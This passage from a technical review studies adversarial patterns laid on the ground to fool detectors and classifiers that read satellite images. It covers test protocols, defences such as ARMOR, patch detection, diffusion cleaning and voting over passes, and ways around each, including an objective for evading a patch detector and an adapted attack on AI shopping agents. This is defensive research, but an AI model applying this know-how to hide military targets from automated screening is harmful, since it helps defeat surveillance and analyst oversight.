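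DARN's design makes it particularly important to test it with an adapted attack. If dropout stays active when the model is in use, as the paper's description suggests, the gradient changes from run to run, so an attack step based on a single run may go in the wrong direction. An adapted attack would average the gradient over many runs, much as EOT averages over views. It could also try to push the difficulty estimate up or down, whichever weakens the decoder. Even then, the result would apply only to edited image files, since Yadav and Sawai tested no patch.

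### A protocol for a multi-pass test

The following protocol is a synthesis of the methods above, not an established standard.

1. Fix the pattern and the goal before the first test pass. The designer may use earlier images and other sites, but none of the test images. The tester writes down the target error, the alarm threshold, the models and the rule for rejecting cloudy images.

2. Choose three similar sites on land the tester controls. One receives the adversarial pattern and one a control pattern, while the third stays clean. The control has the same size, material and colours, with its blocks in random order. The blocks should be at least as wide as a pixel, so that the sensor does not average the control to plain grey while leaving the adversarial pattern visible.

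3. Image all three sites bare on several passes to check that the models score them similarly. Halfway through the test, swap the two patterns, which helps to separate the effect of the design from that of the site.

4. For every pass, record the satellite, time, off-nadir angle, viewing direction, GSD along both image axes, sun position and haze estimate. Keep the original image and the settings for terrain correction, tiling and resizing. A photograph from the ground records dirt, wear and snow.

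5. Run the model used for the design and at least one model of a different type. If the operator uses a defence, design a second pattern against the defended model and give it a site of its own.

6. Report every pass, including failures. If p_k is the model's score for the correct answer at the pattern site on pass k, and c_k is its score at the control site, the effect of the design is

$$e_k = c_k - p_k$$

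7. Give the average of e_k, its lowest value and its highest value, along with the number of passes on which the pattern met its goal. The lowest value is the worst pass for an attacker who needs constant concealment. The highest is the worst pass for an operator who cannot afford a single error.

8. Apply the operator's own rule for combining passes, such as adding the scores or raising an alert after any detection. Report the combined decision separately for the pattern, control and clean sites.

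The number of passes limits what the test can prove. If a pattern succeeds on all of 10 independent passes, its true success rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence. With 20 successes in 20 passes, that minimum rises to 86%. Passes on consecutive days share much of the same weather and vegetation, so they provide less independent evidence than passes spread over a year. Repeating the test at several groups of sites would also show whether the pattern works elsewhere.

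## Detecting and resisting ground patterns

Every published defence against adversarial patterns has a drawback, a known workaround, or both. Retraining the detector is the defence best supported by tests on overhead images, while almost nobody has tested image cleaning against visible patches. Combining images from several satellite passes can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how often the pattern works.

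### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the model attacked images with their correct labels and designs new attacks as the model changes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{r \in R} J\big(f_\theta(x \oplus r),\, y\big)\right]$$

The inner step finds the pattern r that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to resist it. Xu and colleagues report that this adversarial training made scene classifiers much more resistant, but the first study they describe tested only a single-step attack. They add that the method needs labelled images and significantly lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, cite an adversarially trained detector whose mAP on clean images fell by 36%. They also tried adversarial training with a few hundred images and found that it was unstable and gave bad results in every test.

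Their alternative, ARMOR, replaces designed attacks with random ones. After ordinary training on images of the site, the detector trains on images in which everything outside the boxes around the cars is black and each car carries a patch of random colours. This pushes the detector to rely on the car itself and to tolerate objects on its roof. A final stage adds images with normal backgrounds, because without them the detector reported many cars that weren't there, and its average precision on clean images fell from 1.00 to 0.64.

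The main test used 843 images of the street from Du and colleagues' field test, with 63 held back for scoring. The table gives the detector's average confidence for cars. The transferred patch was made using the detector before it was trained on any images of the street.

| Defence | No patch | Transferred patch | Patch designed on the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
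| Patch masking (PAD) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.30 or less |
| JPEG cleaning (SHIELD) | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.30 or less |
| Averaging over noisy copies | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 or less |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

If anything, the last column understates ARMOR's lead, because only ARMOR faced an attack tailored to it. For masking, JPEG compression and averaging, the researchers reused the patch they had designed on the ordinary retrained detector, without adapting it to the added defence. A control patch of random colours lowered ARMOR's confidence only to 0.87.

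ARMOR reduced performance only slightly on ordinary images of the street. But with fast-moving toy cars that had no patch, motion blur lowered its confidence to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary training.

ARMOR also did worse against a better attack, in which Wang and colleagues started the design from random colours instead of the transferred patch. Its average confidence fell to 0.48. That still beats the other defences but is just below the usual detection threshold of 0.5, so the detector would probably miss many of the cars.

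Blacking out backgrounds might also help against patterned ground. Strips laid around the car left ARMOR's confidence at 0.78, but those strips weren't designed to fool ARMOR. A car spans only a few pixels in a satellite image, so a detector may need the surroundings more, and ignoring them could reduce accuracy more.

### Finding and masking patches

An operator can run a second detector that looks for the patterns themselves. Van Etten's earlier patch detector was almost perfect on designs it had trained on. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) also tested unfamiliar designs. He trained a new detector on ten patches, then tested it on drone images in which software had pasted those ten and 14 new ones onto vehicles. Its F1 score averaged 0.75 on the familiar patches and 0.64 on the new ones. Most patches were easier to detect than vehicles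 without patches, on which the vehicle detector scored 0.55.

The exceptions were two black-and-white patches, on which the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. They cut the vehicle detector's score to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suggests that the patch detector missed them because they were greyscale and its training patches were in colour. That explanation looks incomplete, because two of the training patches have "gray" in their names and the detector scored 0.61 to 0.89 on four other unfamiliar "gray" patches.

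An attacker who knows about the patch detector can look for such exceptions deliberately. If g is its confidence that a patch is present, the attacker can maximise

$$J\big(f(x \oplus r),\, y\big) - \mu\, g(x \oplus r)$$

where μ sets the importance of staying hidden. The two goals conflict to some extent. In Van Etten's tests, larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find.

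Finding and masking a patch does not recover what the patch covers. PAD looks for regions with unusual information content and compression behaviour, then masks them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, PAD found only one of two patches, and the vehicle detector still missed that car after its patch was masked. Masking removes the design's influence but leaves a blank area on the roof, much like a control pattern. In satellite images, masking could also remove ordinary objects with regular patterns, such as solar farms.

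Other programs try to identify the kind of manipulation, which would help an operator decide whether to suspect the file. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) compared 20 model architectures on authentic images, AI-generated manipulations, pixel-level changes and adversarial patches. The architectures included ordinary image networks, models pretrained on satellite data and vision-language models. The models generally recognised patches and generated content more easily than pixel-level changes, and had the most difficulty telling subtle pixel changes from authentic images. They were less reliable on new variants of an attack and on images from other collections.

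A program trained to detect pasted patches might not recognise a real ground pattern. If it has learned to spot the unnaturally sharp edges of pasted patches, it would find none in a satellite image of a printed sheet, because the image has not been edited.

### Cleaning images before analysis

Cleaning tries to remove the attack before the model reads the image. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called UAD-RS. They first train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove noise from clean overhead images. To clean an attacked image x, they mix it with random noise η:

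$$x_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\, \eta$$

The weight ᾱ_T falls as the number of steps T rises, so more steps add more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in T steps, and ideally the attack disappears with it. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without destroying the scene. To choose the noise level, the program cleans 100 attacked images at each of 12 levels and compares the classifier's internal features for the cleaned images with those for unattacked images. An operator with a single suspicious image would have no such batch to tune on.

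The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, on two collections of overhead scenes, UCM and AID. Without an attack, its accuracy was 96.4% on both.

| Attack | UCM, not cleaned | UCM, cleaned | AID, cleaned | AID, cleaned by a model trained on UCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 33.9% | 78.0% | 66.5% | 54.9% |
| Several small steps | 0.0% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 37.4% |
| Mixup, designed on another model | 3.6% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 23.2% |

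Cleaning recovered much, but far from all, of the lost accuracy. On AID with this classifier, the older PSGAN method did better against five of the seven attacks tested, by up to 14 points. Yu and colleagues describe its advantage as marginal.

The UAD-RS paper does not report accuracy on unattacked images after cleaning, so the method's effect on them is unknown. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that diffusion cleaners lower accuracy on images that differ slightly from their training data and are particularly sensitive to colour. The last column of the table is consistent with this, since using a diffusion model from another collection lowered accuracy by a further 11 to 19 points. A new season or sensor could have a similar effect. The repeated steps also take time, which matters for an archive of millions of images.

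None of these tests included a patch. All seven attacks changed pixels directly, usually by amounts too small to see. With the standard noise schedule for such models, the noise tested would have a standard deviation of about 6 to 52 brightness levels out of 255. That can mask a faint change, but a black-and-white pattern varies by up to 255 levels, often over blocks several pixels wide. Cleaning that preserves roofs and roads would probably preserve the pattern too. Yu and colleagues also warn that very bright pixels in high-contrast images can cause uneven cleaning, and a white sheet on dark ground would cause the same problem.

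Attacks adapted to the defence are even more effective. *ADBM* (2024) describes one against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean everyday photographs. The attack computed gradients through the whole cleaning process and averaged them over many random draws of noise. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on attacked images to 45.8%, from the 71.3% its developers had reported. Yu and colleagues designed their white-box attacks against the classifiers alone, so their figures could also fall under an adapted attack.

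Cleaning methods that need less computation are even easier to get around. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two of them, JPEG compression and added random noise, on AI agents that read shopping pages. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy on 60 attacked pages fell from 40% to 8% with JPEG compression and from 40% to 12% with noise. The defences also lowered accuracy on ordinary pages, by 3.0 and 3.4 points respectively. Printable patches resist JPEG compression even when the attack doesn't account for it, because their designers already make them smooth.

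### Do pasted patches predict real ones?

Most of this evidence comes from digital tests. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), which used pasted patches to hide aircraft from a detector, calls for validation with real patches on real aircraft. Hingun, Sitawarin and Li (2022) warn in *REAP* that simple pasting can give misleading results. Their benchmark of more than 14,000 road signs adjusts each patch to the sign's angle, position and lighting.

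Wang and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They scored three detectors on printed roof patches in the same street setting:

| Detector | Confidence with pasted patch | Confidence with printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the street | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary training | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The digital test ranked the detectors in the same order as the printed test, and its results were close to the printed ones for two of them. The printed test had no random-colour control, but it used the same kind of patch against every detector, so covering the roof cannot by itself explain the differences between them.

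Tests with digitally pasted patches therefore seem to be a fair guide to physical performance when they reproduce the real site, viewing height and patch size. They were much less reliable for Du and colleagues' car park and for the desert trial. In satellite images, blur and haze would probably weaken the attack, but they could also make the pattern harder for a patch detector to find. A digital test may therefore exaggerate how well both the attack and the defence work.

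### Voting over five passes

An operator can also label each pass separately and accept the label that wins a majority. Suppose a pattern produces the attacker's label on any one pass with probability p. If five passes are independent, the chance that at least three get that label is

$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

The chance that at least one gets it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The table applies both formulas to the rates Czaja and colleagues measured in edited images for a 50 m square.

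| Success on each pass | Attacker's label wins the vote | Attacker's label appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 19.2% | 5% | 66% |
| 53.1% | 56% | 98% |

Taking a majority vote across satellite passes lowers the attacker's chance of success if the pattern works less than half the time on a single pass, and raises it if the pattern works more than half the time. If one false report is enough to trigger a response, each extra pass gives the attacker another chance.

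An attacker can more easily keep the correct label from winning a vote than make a chosen label win. The same two designs caused some wrong label in 50.8% and 67.3% of images. At those rates, the correct label would fail to get a majority in about 51% and 80% of votes. Accepting the most common label, even without a majority, would help the operator when the wrong labels differ from one another.

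Combining passes usually improves accuracy on ordinary images, as it did for CNN-I, but it delays the result. With one usable image a week, the fifth arrives four weeks after the first, and an aircraft or ship may have left by then.

Real passes are not independent, because they show the same pattern at the same site and usually go through the same model. Passes in one month also share similar vegetation and sun height. Suppose the 19.2% average came from a pattern that worked on 80% of passes at 24% of sites and never worked elsewhere. The attacker's label would then win 23% of five-pass votes, compared with 5% if passes were independent. Voting would help the attacker, because 23% is higher than the 19.2% average for single passes. Using more than one model and choosing passes from different seasons, directions and satellites should reduce this correlation.

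### Disagreement as a warning

Even when a vote gives the wrong answer, the split between passes can reveal a problem. If the model labels the site correctly whenever the pattern fails, the five passes disagree with probability

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

This is about 66% for the weaker pattern and 94% for the stronger one, again assuming independence.

However, snow, harvests, haze and long shadows also change a model's answers. If a model is right on 90% of ordinary passes and its errors are independent, it labels all five passes correctly at only 59% of sites. At nearly all of the other 41%, the passes would disagree, triggering a warning. If one site in 10,000 had the stronger pattern, only about one in 4,400 warnings would come from a site with that pattern.

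Operators can make the warning more useful by comparing images from the same season in different years and checking similar sites nearby. If snow caused the disagreement, neighbouring sites should show the same disagreement. A label that changes at only one site is more suspicious. A pattern that succeeds on every pass would still trigger no warning.

### Comparing sensors

Extra wavelength bands or a radar image can expose a pattern designed for only a few bands. In simulation, paint rarely fooled the cloud detector that used all 13 Sentinel-2 bands. The operator has to pay for the extra images, which may come from a different day. If either sensor can raise an alert, two sensors that each have a false alarm at 5% of sites would together have one at almost 10%, assuming their errors are independent. An attacker could respond with metal reflectors under the paint or a heated dummy vehicle.

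Comparing ordinary images from different suppliers works better against edited files than against real patterns on the ground. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of trees. The repetition made the edit easy to spot, and other suppliers' images showed the buildings. A real sheet would appear in every supplier's images, although a different pixel size or viewing angle might stop it from misleading the model.

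### Will an analyst notice?

One reason to doubt the threat is that a large, bright pattern attracts attention. Someone looking at a patched aircraft would still see an aircraft with a strange sheet on it. Van Etten questions whether a patch counts as camouflage if it is easier to find than the vehicle beneath it.

The usual reply is that an analyst may never look at the image. Braun, Reisman and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning-Based Overhead Imaging*, write that intelligence analysts increasingly use machine learning to separate important targets from ordinary objects. Adamowski (2026), in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*, reports that Poland's military has ordered software for automated analysis of satellite images. The software analyzes radar images, in which a printed pattern would barely appear, and analysts may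 still check its results. But the order shows that armed forces are buying automated screening.

The objection that human analysts would notice a pattern depends on which images the software sends them. If they receive only images with detections, a pattern that hides an aircraft also keeps the image from reaching them, while a pattern that creates a false aircraft causes the image to be sent. The objection is therefore strong for false objects and for sites that people already watch, but weak for hidden objects in a wide-area search.

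Random checks would close part of this gap. If analysts inspect 1% of the images that the software calls empty, they need about 230 images of a site for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. With one usable image a day, that takes more than seven months. Inspecting 10% cuts the wait to about 22 days but requires ten times as much work. The analyst also has to recognise the pattern, and an attacker could make it resemble a sports court or lay harmless decoys elsewhere to waste analysts' time. But a sheet that stays in place for months appears in many archived images, and an analyst who recognises it once can recheck them all.
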